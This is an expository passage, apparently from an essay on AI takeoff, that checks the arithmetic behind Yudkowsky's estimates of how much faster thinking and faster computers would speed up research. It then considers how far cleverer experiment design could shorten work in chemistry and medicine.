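If thinking takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought would only double its pace. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. If the rest of their work took as long as before, thinking would have to take up 98 per cent of their time at present. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up the same research at most fivefold, so computing could take up to 80 per cent of the time. If thinking and computing never overlapped, a fiftyfold gain from thinking and a full fivefold gain from computers could not both be right, because the two shares would add up to more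 than 100 per cent. Yudkowsky partly avoids this conflict by supposing that faster researchers would choose smaller experiments.

A cleverer mind could save time in biology by choosing the few experiments that would rule out the most theories, or by simulating some experiments. The amount of time saved would probably vary a great deal. A chemist might replace a thousand reactions with ten well-chosen ones, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug prevents dementia over 20 years can't find out for certain in a month.
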